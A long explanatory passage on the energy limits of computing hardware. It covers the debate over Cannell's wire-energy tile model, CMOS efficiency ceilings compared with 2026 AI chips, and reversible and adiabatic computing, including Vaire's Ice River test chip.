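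A commenter under Byrnes's post traced the tiles back to the papers by Cavin and Zhirnov that Cannell cited. Cavin and Zhirnov were modelling the densest possible processor, in which switches and wires are both about one tile in size and each switch must pass its output to around four others. They calculated how many electrons the connecting wires must contain for every receiving switch to have a better than even chance of detecting an electron. The result was roughly one switching energy per tile, which they used as a shortcut. For longer wires they used the capacitor formula, as Byrnes does. Their energy per tile comes from delivering a bit to several places in a very dense device, and does not apply to a signal travelling along a single wire.

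### The coaxial cable

Another participant, who used the name spxtr and worked in nanoelectronics, tested Cannell's figure against a real cable. Ege Erdil, who estimated the CMOS ceiling with Ho, had suggested such a test. Erdil agreed that the tile model was unphysical but suspected that a cable would not beat Cannell's figure by much.

The cable, called LDF5-50A, loses 10.9 decibels per 100 metres at a frequency of 5 gigahertz. The calculation goes as follows.

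1. A transmitter feeds one watt into 100 metres of cable. A loss of 10.9 decibels leaves about 8% of the power, so roughly 0.08 watts come out and the cable turns 0.92 watts into heat.
2. Thermal noise has a power of kT times the bandwidth. At 370 kelvin and 5 gigahertz this is 2.5 × 10^-11 watts, about three billion times weaker than the signal that arrives.
3. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry bits without errors. The rate is B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the bandwidth and S/N the ratio of signal to noise. Here it is about 1.6 × 10^11 bits per second.
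4. Dividing 0.92 watts by this rate and by the 100,000 millimetres of cable gives about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre.

This is less than a hundredth of the lowest figure in Cannell's range. Using less power would lower the loss per bit further, because the heat falls in proportion to the power while the bit rate falls much more slowly. Erdil calculated that the loss approaches 3 × 10^-25 joules per bit per millimetre only as the bit rate approaches zero.

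The calculation leaves out several things that matter on a chip. The cable is more than two centimetres thick, hundreds of thousands of times the spacing of chip wires, and its thick copper has very little resistance. The bit rate also assumes ideal coding, which would require a receiver to distinguish about 65,000 voltage levels ten billion times a second, far more than practical receivers can manage. Cannell replied that real coaxial links use 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre. That is 20 to 80 times spxtr's figure, but still below 10 fJ.

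The example also leaves out the transmitter and receiver. Miller estimates that the circuits that handle timing and combine data streams use about 2 pJ per bit. This adds only 0.02 fJ per millimetre over 100 metres, but it would add 2,000 fJ on a one-millimetre wire, far more than charging the wire takes. A long cable can also carry many pulses at once, each charging only the stretch it occupies. A chip wire is much shorter than one pulse, so every change of bit charges the whole wire. The example therefore refutes the idea of a minimum loss for sending bits through copper, but it doesn't show how to save energy on a chip.

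### The prize contest

Gietelink Oldenziel had offered his prize because Cannell's analysis impressed him and he could not judge it himself. He promised to reward entries that moved the debate forward, whether or not they were right. In July 2023 he announced four winners, Byrnes, spxtr, Erdil and DaemonicSigil, who each received $150. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

The organiser had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk about it, but the debate changed his mind. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model "seems likely invalid", or at least needed a more detailed statement and peer review. He still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible. He described his judgement as a layman's, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the calculations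 that caused it.

In his reply to Byrnes, Cannell regretted calling the limit "fundamental" and said he had meant a trade-off between energy, size and speed. Wires that represent each bit with something larger, such as an electromagnetic wave, can be far more efficient but take up more room. He estimated that carbon nanotubes might need only 0.1 fJ per bit per millimetre but would be much slower than copper. He also noted that nerve fibres and copper wires use similar energy per bit and distance, and he doubted that evolution and human engineers had both reached that level by chance.

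The narrower claim is more reasonable, since a designer who wants very dense wiring has fewer ways to save energy. But the similarity between nerves and copper can be explained without a limit on the scale of kT per nanometre, because both carry signals by charging a capacitor, and capacitance per unit length depends only weakly on size. The tile model works as a rule of thumb for wires at around 1 volt, but it does not show that wires at much lower voltages would lose as much energy.

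### Switches for lower voltages

Ordinary transistors cannot use most of this headroom. At room temperature, their gate voltage must change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts for a working circuit, but at that voltage a transistor carries at most four times as much current when on as when off. Other estimates put the most energy-efficient voltage at about 0.2 volts and the lowest practical one at 0.5 volts. Lowering the voltage from 0.5 to 0.2 volts would cut wire losses by a factor of six.

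Larger savings would require a different kind of switch, or a way to raise the voltage at the end of each wire. Byrnes lists several options, most of them from the work of Eli Yablonovitch, a Berkeley professor who directed a research centre on low-energy electronics. The centre received $50 million from the US National Science Foundation over ten years.

- **Tunnel transistors** control a current of electrons that pass through an energy barrier by quantum tunnelling. An ordinary transistor has to stop electrons from climbing over its barrier, and this is where the 60-millivolt rule comes from. Byrnes thinks tunnel transistors probably work in theory but is not sure.
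- **Nanomechanical switches** open and close a circuit by moving a tiny metal arm. The arm can hold a charge of 1,000 electrons, so one millivolt acts on it with the same energy as one volt acting on a single electron. Byrnes sees no fundamental obstacle but expects problems with speed, reliability and contacts that stick together.
- **Step-up converters** would keep ordinary transistors and raise the voltage just before each one. In one design, the low voltage makes a piezoelectric block expand and squeeze a second block, which then produces a higher voltage. A group at IBM worked on this and seems to have given up. Certain ferroelectric materials might also amplify voltages.

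Even with step-up converters, the transistor still needs its usual energy, and the wire has to deliver it. If wires and transistors each used half of a chip's energy, perfect converters could at most halve the total. A switch that worked at a few millivolts could also reduce the switching energy, down to the tens of kT that reliability requires.

A simpler method, already in use, is to send a reduced voltage along the wire and amplify it at the other end. At Nvidia, Nishi, Poulton and colleagues built such a link in a 5-nanometre process, with a driver that uses less than half the power of a conventional one. The link used 190 fJ per bit over 1.2 millimetres of on-chip wire, or about 160 fJ per millimetre. Charging a wire of that length to the full 0.75-volt supply would take only about 34 fJ per bit. Each wire in the link carries 25 billion bits per second, and the circuits that make this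 speed possible probably use most of the energy. Reducing the voltage on the wire therefore saves energy only if the circuits at either end use little themselves.

In 2023, Byrnes thought his options were physically sound but was "not particularly holding my breath" for factories to adopt them. Chip voltages in 2026 show no sign of the change he described. Tingbo He (2026) reports in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* that the AI block of Huawei's Kirin 2026 phone chip runs at 0.55 to 0.7 volts, down from 0.85 volts in its predecessor but still hundreds of times the voltage Byrnes calculated for a wire.

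### Optical links

Light can carry a bit without charging a wire. Only the detector and the transistor connected to it have to reach the full voltage. Miller explains that the detector also steps up the voltage. A one-nanowatt light beam has an electric field equivalent to about 0.6 millivolts across the beam, but each photon the detector absorbs can give an electron about 1 eV of energy, so the output can reach nearly 1 volt. Miller calculates that a pulse of about 0.2 fJ, or around 1,500 photons, could switch a transistor wired directly to a detector one micrometre wide.

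The light source and its control circuits use much more. Miller's goal in 2016 was a total of 10 fJ per bit for any distance between one centimetre and ten metres, when existing links used picojoules or more. In August 2025, the company Avicena was promising links that use less than 1 pJ per bit, according to Converge Digest's *Hot Interconnects* (2025). The links use tiny light-emitting diodes (microLEDs) and are meant to connect the processors in an AI cluster. This is a sales claim, and even if it is accurate, the links use up to 100 times as much energy per bit as Miller's goal.

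At 1 pJ per bit, light uses less energy than a plain 0.5-volt wire only beyond 80 millimetres, more than the width of an ordinary chip. At 10 fJ, the break-even distance would fall to 0.8 millimetres. Light could then replace the longest wires on a chip, but not the short ones between neighbouring transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that a current AI chip has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, much less than the 1,500-nanometre wavelength of the infrared light that Miller assumes. Byrnes agrees with Cannell here, and knows of no plan for optical links that could replace more than 90% of the wire length on a chip.

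Companies are instead bringing optics closer to the chip. In its coverage of the chip conference ISSCC 2026, SemiAnalysis described Nvidia and Broadcom designs that put the optical parts in the same package as the processor. This shortens the electrical path to the optics but doesn't change the wires inside the processor.

### Shorter wires

Engineers can also save energy by placing transistors closer together. Huawei divides parts of its Kirin 2026 chip between two layers of silicon and joins them with about 50 million vertical connections, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart. Signals that used to cross hundreds of micrometres of chip can instead travel a few micrometres to the other layer. Tingbo He of Huawei reports that this shortened the wires carrying these signals by 20% in typical processor cores and by up to 70% on some critical paths.

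The AI block does the same work as its predecessor with 66% less power. Most of the saving comes from lowering the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, which reduces V² by 58%, so shorter wires and all other changes together cut the remaining power by about a fifth. Stacking also helped lower the voltage, because it made room for more processor cores to share the work, and each could then run more slowly. These are the company's own measurements, but they fit the CV² formula. The gain did not require a new kind of switch.

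## How far today's chips are from the limits

A chip uses most of its energy to switch transistors and charge wires. Ho and colleagues estimated how little energy each could take in CMOS and added the two to get a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule.

### The CMOS ceiling, term by term

The model is a sum of two products:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per unit length × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

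Each quantity has a range. The middle column gives the geometric mean of the two ends, which is above the low end by the same factor as it is below the high end.

| Quantity | Range at the limit | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Capacitance of the wires | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 0.6 pF/cm |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
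| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The energy per switch, taken from earlier studies of irreversible circuits, ranges from about 7 to 240 kT. The low end is too optimistic for a processor, because a switch with a barrier that low would fail about once in every 1,400 switchings. The middle value is about 1.1 eV, within the 1 to 1.5 eV that a reliable switch needs.

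Ho and colleagues estimated the number of switches from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier. Its 16 AND gates and 12 adders take 368 transistors, which they rounded down to 300 to allow for clever design. In a working chip, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any clock cycle, so the lowest plausible number is 30. For the upper figure of 3,000, they assumed ten times as many transistors, to cover control circuits and other overhead, with nearly all of them switching.

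Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, shows that such overhead is realistic. It has 80 billion transistors, or about 148,000 for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 uses ten times as many per operation as the 4,800 that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

The model assumes that each switch charges one wire. In current chips, the wire per transistor is about 240 nanometres long, five times the spacing between transistor gates. Ho and colleagues kept that ratio but assumed the spacing would shrink to 38 nanometres in the worst case and 2.5 nanometres in the best. They set the minimum voltage at 100 millivolts because they doubted that complex circuits could work at the theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts.

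With every quantity at its middle value, the switches use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires use about the same, 5.5 × 10^-17. Together they would allow about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. The published estimate is half that because Ho and colleagues drew random values from the ranges many times, on a logarithmic scale, and calculated the total for each draw. A single unfavorable value for the wires makes an operation use a lot of energy however little the switches use, and this lowers the average number of operations per joule.

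The results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so the ceiling could plausibly lie anywhere between 10^15 and 2 × 10^16. The spread comes from the ranges chosen for the estimate, not from measurement.

### What the model leaves out

Ho and colleagues defined CMOS narrowly, so that the ceiling would apply to the kind of chip that factories make now. They excluded:

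- reversible circuits;
- analog circuits, which compute with continuous voltages or currents instead of bits;
- devices that represent bits with light or electron spin instead of charge;
- in-memory computing, which does arithmetic where the data is stored;
- engineered nanomaterials, such as carbon nanotube wires.

Any of these could in principle exceed the ceiling. The model also leaves out two drawbacks of ordinary chips, one of which is leakage. Ho and colleagues calculated that leakage would be negligible in most cases, since modern transistors leak thousands of times less than older designs.

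Memory also takes energy, and this matters more. The wire lengths in the model cover only the arithmetic unit. Fetching a 4-bit number from a separate memory chip takes about 20 picojoules (5 per bit), as much as 94,000 operations at the ceiling, so a chip would have to use each number it fetched about 100,000 times before arithmetic took more energy than memory. A complete computer will therefore fall well short of 4.7 × 10^15 unless its memory improves too.

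### The AI chips of 2026

The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. It has no 4-bit mode, so Ho and colleagues had to convert their 4-bit ceiling to 16 bits to compare it with the chip. The newest AI chips do 4-bit arithmetic in hardware, so they can be compared with the ceiling directly.

Nvidia lists its Rubin chip at 35 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second, or 50 × 10^15 in a "sparse" mode. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains that the chip skips values close to zero in this mode. The higher figure therefore includes operations the chip never performs, so the lower, "dense" figure is the right one for measuring energy per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* says the chip's power rating has risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Nvidia gives a maximum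 of 227 kilowatts for a full rack of 72 chips.

AMD rates its MI455X at 40.3 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second but publishes no power figure for the chip. A rack of 72 of them draws 225 to 245 kilowatts, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*. Microsoft's *Maia 200* describes a smaller chip that runs AI models at just over 10 × 10^15 operations per second on 750 watts.

| System | Dense 4-bit operations per second | Power | Operations per joule | Headroom to the CMOS ceiling |
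|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin, one chip | 3.5 × 10^16 | 2.3 kW | 1.5 × 10^13 | 310-fold |
| Nvidia Rubin, rack of 72 | 2.5 × 10^18 | 227 kW | 1.1 × 10^13 | 420-fold |
| AMD MI455X, rack of 72 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 225–245 kW | 1.2–1.3 × 10^13 | 360- to 400-fold |
| Microsoft Maia 200, one chip | 1.0 × 10^16 | 750 W | 1.4 × 10^13 | 350-fold |

The rack figures are lower partly because they include ordinary processors and network switches. A comparison table in heise online's *Microsoft Azure* lists an estimated power draw of 880 watts for the Maia 200, which would raise its headroom to about 410-fold. Sharma's higher figure for Rubin, 2.5 × 10^13, would match the sparse rate at a power draw of 2 kilowatts.

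Nvidia also advertises a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips and a peak of 1.4 × 10^21 dense operations per second. That is 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule for the whole site, better than Nvidia's own rack, but the site could not sustain this peak. Racks holding 40,000 chips would need 126 megawatts to run at full power. The design relies on software that moves power between racks, since they rarely all need their maximum at once.

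Chips are even less efficient in actual use. AMD measured 20 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second on the MI455X, half the advertised peak, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD MI400 GPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). AI chips account for only about 40% of the power used in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Better software, cooling and networks could recover some of these losses without changing the transistors.

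### Why the number of bits changes the answer

Rubin performs about ten times as many operations per joule as the H100, yet it appears to have more headroom, 310-fold instead of 207-fold. This is because of how Ho and colleagues converted between precisions. The number of gates in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so they assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Dividing their ceiling for 4-bit operations by 16 gave 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

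Real chips gain much less from lower precision. Rubin is 8.75 times faster at 4 bits than at 16, while the MI455X and the Maia 200 are 8 times faster. In the previous generation, Nvidia's B300 was 6 times faster and AMD's MI355X was 4 times faster, according to StorageReview's figures. Amazon's Trainium 3 runs no faster at 4 bits than at 8.

Only the multiplier's energy use falls with the square of the number of bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the energy of multiplying to a sixteenth, but the energy of moving each number falls only to about a quarter. Chips also still add up the products at higher precision, which limits the savings. If a chip used half its energy on multiplying and half on moving data, switching from 16 to 4 bits would make it 6.4 times as efficient.

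If Ho and colleagues had used Rubin's ratio of 8.75, the H100's headroom would have been about 380-fold. Rubin performs 1.7 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, which is 170 times below their 16-bit ceiling. The same model therefore gives between 170-fold and 420-fold for one chip, depending on the precision and on whether the count includes the rest of the rack. This range matters less than the factor-of-five uncertainty in the ceiling itself, and the evidence doesn't support an estimate more precise than a few hundred-fold.

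### Forethought's higher ceiling

Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives a much larger figure in its research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). It accepts the 200-fold estimate for present technology, then estimates the limit for other irreversible hardware. Assuming ten erasures for each 8-bit operation, it calculates from the Landauer limit a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. It puts current chips at about 10^13, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below that ceiling. The figure for current chips is still roughly right, since Rubin reaches 7.6 × 10^12 at 8 bits.

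The two ceilings are 3.8 orders of magnitude apart. By Forethought's reckoning an operation needs at least 2.9 × 10^-20 joules, and by Ho and colleagues' central estimate it needs 2.1 × 10^-16, about 7,000 times as much. The middle values of their model show where the difference comes from:

- **Reliability** accounts for a factor of 60, because each switch loses 1.7 × 10^-19 joules instead of the Landauer minimum.
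- **Extra transistors** account for a factor of 30, because an operation takes 300 switches instead of ten erasures.
- **Wires** double the total.
- **Uncertainty** roughly doubles it again, because of the way the random draws combine.

These factors multiply to 7,200. The comparison slightly favors the CMOS ceiling because it sets 4-bit operations against 8-bit ones. By Forethought's reasoning, a 4-bit operation would need only about five erasures, which would widen the gap to just over four orders of magnitude.

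*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the reliability limit for ordinary digital logic at about 100 kT per switch, and adds that neural networks could run below that level because they tolerate some errors. The savings are limited, though, because errors rise much faster than energy falls. Lowering the barrier from 40 to 20 kT would halve the energy but make errors about 500 million times more common.

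### Ten erasures per operation

Forethought gets its figure of ten erased bits per operation by counting inputs and outputs. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and calls the result a rough estimate.

Most of the operations in an ordinary circuit are intermediate steps. Each new set of numbers overwrites every gate's output, erasing about one bit per output. The 4-bit multiplier in Ho and colleagues' paper has 16 AND gates with one output each and 12 adders with two outputs each, so it erases about 40 bits. An 8-bit multiplier of the same design has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, so it erases about 176 bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers erases only about 16.

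AI chips mostly alternate multiplication and addition, so the average is close to 100 erasures per operation. The floating-point numbers these chips use need a smaller multiplier but extra circuits for exponents and rounding. With 100 erasures, the ceiling drops to about 3.5 × 10^18 operations per joule and the headroom to 5.5 orders of magnitude.

A machine could get down to ten only through reversible computing, which means undoing its intermediate steps instead of overwriting them. Forethought presents its ceiling as a limit for non-reversible hardware, but the figure depends on the unstated assumption that the circuits are almost entirely reversible.

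Ten erasures per operation is not a true minimum either. Multiplying large matrices uses each input many times, so the inputs stay in memory anyway. In whole-number arithmetic, a machine that adds a product to a running total can recover the old total by subtracting the product again. In principle, nothing has to be erased until the whole sum is finished, so the average could be far below ten erasures per operation. Forethought notes that reversible computing could exceed its ceiling of 6.5 orders of magnitude. That ceiling is best read as falling between the limits for two kinds of machine. It is about ten times too high for a machine that erases bits at every operation, and too low for a reversible one.

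### How fast efficiency has improved

Koomey's law is the observation that computing efficiency doubles at regular intervals. Since 2000, the pace has slowed to one doubling every 2.6 years. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, in which transistors ran at lower voltages as they shrank.

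Later studies found similar rates of improvement. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the best efficiency of high-performance computers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) shows the record rising from 4.5 billion operations per joule in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023, a doubling about every two and a half years. Specialisation contributed to the gain, because many of these machines adopted graphics chips, which use less energy on control circuits than ordinary processors. Lower precision did not contribute, because the machines are ranked on 64-bit arithmetic. The most recent lists in the 2025 study showed no significant improvement.

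AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reported in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the energy efficiency of leading chips in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every two years. Its 2026 overview still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year.

Rubin does not keep up with that trend at 16 bits. The H100 came out in 2022, and 40% annual improvement over four years would have made Rubin 3.8 times as efficient. Its 16-bit efficiency is only about 1.2 times the H100's. The rest of its tenfold gain in operations per joule, a factor of nearly nine, comes from using 4-bit numbers. This split somewhat overstates the role of precision, because Nvidia devoted transistors to 4-bit arithmetic that it could have used for 16-bit arithmetic. AMD made a similar choice with the MI455X, which has the same number of execution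 units as its predecessor but four times the 4-bit speed and only twice the 16-bit speed. ServeTheHome thinks it uses more than 2 kilowatts, up from its predecessor's 1.4.

Lower precision cannot supply many more such gains. Going from 4 bits to 1 allows only two more halvings, which would multiply efficiency by perhaps nine at Rubin's rate or 16 by the square law. Many calculations need more than 4 bits, and ServeTheHome reports that Google's latest training chip also supports higher precisions because not all functions work at 4 bits. Gains from going below 4 bits would also not count towards the 4-bit ceiling, since they change what an operation is.

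Gains from specialisation are limited too. At its top speed of 2.4 gigahertz, the MI455X has about 19,000 of its 320 billion transistors for each 4-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle, an operation takes about 1,900 switches, compared with 300, the middle of Ho and colleagues' range. Removing that overhead would give a one-time efficiency gain of about six times.

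Most of the remaining improvement would have to come from reducing the energy used by each switch and its wire. By the same rough calculation, that energy is now about 4 × 10^-17 joules, or 10,000 kT, more than a hundred times the middle of the model's range. Reaching the middle of that range would take wires a fifth as long as today's, with a third of the capacitance per unit length, and an operating voltage of about 0.24 volts instead of 0.7.

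The industry does not expect to reach the limits soon. Its 2022 roadmap, as Ho and colleagues report it, projects that by 2037 gate spacing will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres and voltage will fall to 0.6 volts, with capacitance unchanged. These changes would cut the energy of charging a wire by a factor of only 1.7.

### How long a 200-fold gain would last

If efficiency improves by 40% a year from 2026, a 200-fold improvement would take just under 16 years, and CMOS would reach its ceiling around 2042. At the slower historical rate of one doubling every 2.7 years, it would take about 21 years, until 2047. If we start from the newest chips, which have 300- to 400-fold headroom, it would take about two years longer. At the faster rate, the uncertainty in the ceiling moves the date by about five years in either direction.

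These dates are right only if the pace holds, and the roadmap gives little reason to expect that. If 16-bit efficiency kept growing as slowly as it did from the H100 to Rubin, a 200-fold gain would take about a century. That is probably too pessimistic, because chipmakers will put more effort into other improvements once they run out of gains from lower precision. They also have a growing reason to save energy. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years used about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's 2023 price, so buyers had little to gain from a more efficient chip. Nvidia now advertises Rubin by how much work it does per megawatt.

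AMD is aiming for much faster progress, a 20-fold gain in the efficiency of a whole rack by 2030. It estimates that the MI455X has achieved a 2.4-fold gain. Reaching the goal would require a further gain of about eightfold, or some 70% a year, though improvements in memory and networks would count as well as more efficient arithmetic.

At 40% a year, Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude of efficiency improvement would take 44 years. Ordinary CMOS can supply only the first two or three orders of magnitude, so progress in the later decades would depend on a different kind of device.

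## Reversible computing and other ways around the erasure limit

The best-known candidate is a reversible computer. It would use a different kind of logic to avoid the kT ln 2 of heat for each erased bit. It would also move charge differently, to avoid losing the much larger signal energy that an ordinary circuit drains to ground.

Landauer considered reversible computing in the 1960s and gave up on it. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025), he saw that a computer could avoid erasing anything by recording every operation, but the records would soon fill its memory. Clearing them would release the heat that the machine had avoided producing.

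### Bennett's construction

Charles Bennett, a younger colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way to clear the record without erasing it. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, pointed out that the machine's own steps produced the record, so running those steps in reverse can remove it. His machine works in three stages.

1. It runs the computation forwards and records which rule it applied at each step.
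2. It copies the answer onto a blank tape. This erases nothing, because the tape was blank.
3. It runs the first stage backwards, using the record to undo each step and blanking each entry on the way.

At the end, the machine holds only the input and the answer. Without the second stage, running the computation backwards would turn the answer back into the input.

A reversible gate needs as many outputs as inputs, and each combination of inputs must give a different combination of outputs, as ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains. Unlike an AND gate, the Toffoli gate meets these requirements. It takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

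Suppose a circuit must compute whether three bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It uses two scratch bits, s and u, and an answer bit, r, which all start at 0. The table shows the case where a, b and c are all 1.

| Step | s | u | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip s if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip u if s and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Copy: flip r if u is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
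| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both scratch bits are back at 0 and ready for reuse, and no step erased anything. In his lecture slides, Bennett compares this to laying stepping stones across a river and then removing them. An ordinary circuit would need only two AND gates. A designer could leave out u and write the result straight into r, which would cut the five steps to three.

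### Extra steps and memory

Bennett's method roughly doubles the number of steps. His formal proof gives 4n + 4l + 5 steps for a computation of n steps with an answer l symbols long, but the factor is four rather than two partly because his machine splits each original step into a write and a move.

Memory is the bigger problem, since the record needs an entry for every step. For a job of 10^12 steps that uses 10^9 squares of memory, the record would be a thousand times larger than the memory. Bennett proposed dividing the job into segments, saving a snapshot of the memory after each one, and reusing the space for the record. This reduces the extra storage to about 2√(ns), where n is the number of steps and s is the memory the job uses. In the example that is 6 × 10^10 squares, still about 60 times the job's memory. The machine must also perform every step four times, twice forwards and twice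 backwards.

Bennett later found a method that nests snapshots within snapshots, so that memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. About ten snapshots would be enough for the same job, but the job would take at least 60 times as many steps. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* (2001) describes a range of such compromises between time and memory. At the time, it was still an open question whether any method could keep both close to the original.

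These are the overheads of converting an arbitrary program. Much of the arithmetic in AI, such as adding to a running total, is easier to reverse. But extra steps always matter because each gives off some heat. A machine that performs every step twice saves energy only if a reversible step loses less than half as much energy as an ordinary one.

### Charging a wire slowly

Reversible logic would save almost no energy if engineers built it from ordinary circuits. These circuits lose thousands of kT each time they charge or discharge a wire, and erasure accounts for less than one kT of that. An ordinary circuit charges a wire by connecting it to a fixed voltage V, which turns ½CV² into heat, where C is the wire's capacitance, however low the wire's resistance.

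The loss is much smaller if the supply voltage rises gradually and the wire's voltage follows closely behind. Moving a charge of CV in a time t takes a current of CV/t. A current I in a resistance R produces I²R of heat per second, so the total is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t)CV².

The formula holds when t is much longer than RC, roughly the time the wire needs to charge from a fixed voltage. Engineers call this slow charging adiabatic switching. Lowering the voltage just as gradually returns the charge to the supply, so a full cycle loses 2(RC/t)CV² instead of CV².

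A wire 10 micrometres long with a capacitance of 2 femtofarads, charged to 0.5 volts through a 10,000-ohm transistor, has an RC time constant of 20 picoseconds. An ordinary circuit loses CV², or 500 attojoules (10^-18 joules each), each time it charges and discharges the wire. If the voltage takes one nanosecond to rise and one to fall, the loss is 20 attojoules, 25 times less. With ten nanoseconds each way, it is 2 attojoules, or about 500 kT.

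This method only works with reversible logic. Before the circuit reconnects a charged wire to the supply, the two have to be at the same voltage, or charge will rush across and lose its energy as before. To match the voltages, the circuit needs a separate record of whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1, such as the inputs that produced the bit. A circuit that has already overwritten those inputs cannot recover the charge without losing energy this way.

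Slower switching also requires more hardware to do the same work in the same time. If a chip runs ten times more slowly, each operation loses a tenth as much energy and the chip uses a hundredth of the power. Ten such chips do the work of the original for a tenth of its power. Quanta Magazine notes that this arrangement suits AI, which already spreads its computations over many processors. Hannah Earley, then a researcher at Cambridge, calculated the exact relationship between heat and speed in 2022.

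Reversible chips are hard to justify by electricity savings alone. Based on Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100, replacing one chip with ten that each cost as much but together use a tenth of the energy would save $2,700 in electricity over five years and add $270,000 in chip costs. Reversible chips make more sense where the power supply or cooling is the limit. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) argue that heat already limits chips by preventing designers from using all the transistors at once. Cooler circuits could use the idle transistors and would be easier to stack in layers.

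### What engineers have built

A group at MIT built prototype reversible chips in the 1990s, and Michael Frank joined it as a doctoral student. Funding ran out around 2000. Frank recalls that grant reviewers told him industry should pay, while companies saw no need for reversible chips because ordinary chips were still improving exponentially. He left the field for a time and later built a research group at Sandia National Laboratories, which sent a test chip for manufacture in 2020. In the group's simulations, some adiabatic circuits lost only a few attojoules per transistor.

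IBM used a simpler form of energy recovery in its z13 mainframe processor. A clock signal rises and falls in every cycle regardless of the data, so coils can store its energy and return it without reversible logic. According to ACM's *Saving Power in the Data Center* (2017), this saved half the power in the last stage of the clock network but only 8% of the chip's total.

According to Frank, Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recovering power supply on the same piece of silicon. It comes from Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded in 2021 and Frank later joined. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in tests in August 2025, Ice River used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

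Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times article, reports that Vaire made the chip in a 22-nanometre process, several generations old, and ran it at 500 megahertz. Vaire measured a "recovery factor" of 1.41 for an adder and 1.77 for an array of capacitors, where simulations had predicted 2. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy used by the logic divided by the energy lost per cycle. The adder therefore recovered 29% of its energy, which fits the figure in Science News, and the capacitors recovered 44%.

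These results cover small test circuits, not a processor with memory. The baseline also seems to have been the same circuits on an ordinary abrupt supply. A conventional adder would need fewer transistors, so the advantage over the best conventional design may be smaller than 29%, or may not exist. Earley told Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, that the logic was deliberately simple and unoptimised, and that only the second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. Even taken at face value, a 1.41-fold gain is about what leading AI chips achieve in one ordinary year. Ice River is evidence that the principle works on a chip, but so far it provides little evidence about whether hundredfold gains are possible.

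### Leakage, clocks, errors and area

Leakage sets the most basic limit on adiabatic chips. A slower cycle loses less energy to resistance but more to leakage, because transistors leak current all the time. The total loss is lowest when the two losses are equal. If one transistor per wire in the example above leaked 10 nanoamps, a figure Ho and colleagues cite that is probably too high for modern chips, the best rise time would be 1.4 nanoseconds and the saving would be at most 18-fold. The maximum saving grows only with the square root of the reduction in leakage, so a hundred times less leakage would raise it to about 180-fold, with a best rise time of 14 nanoseconds.

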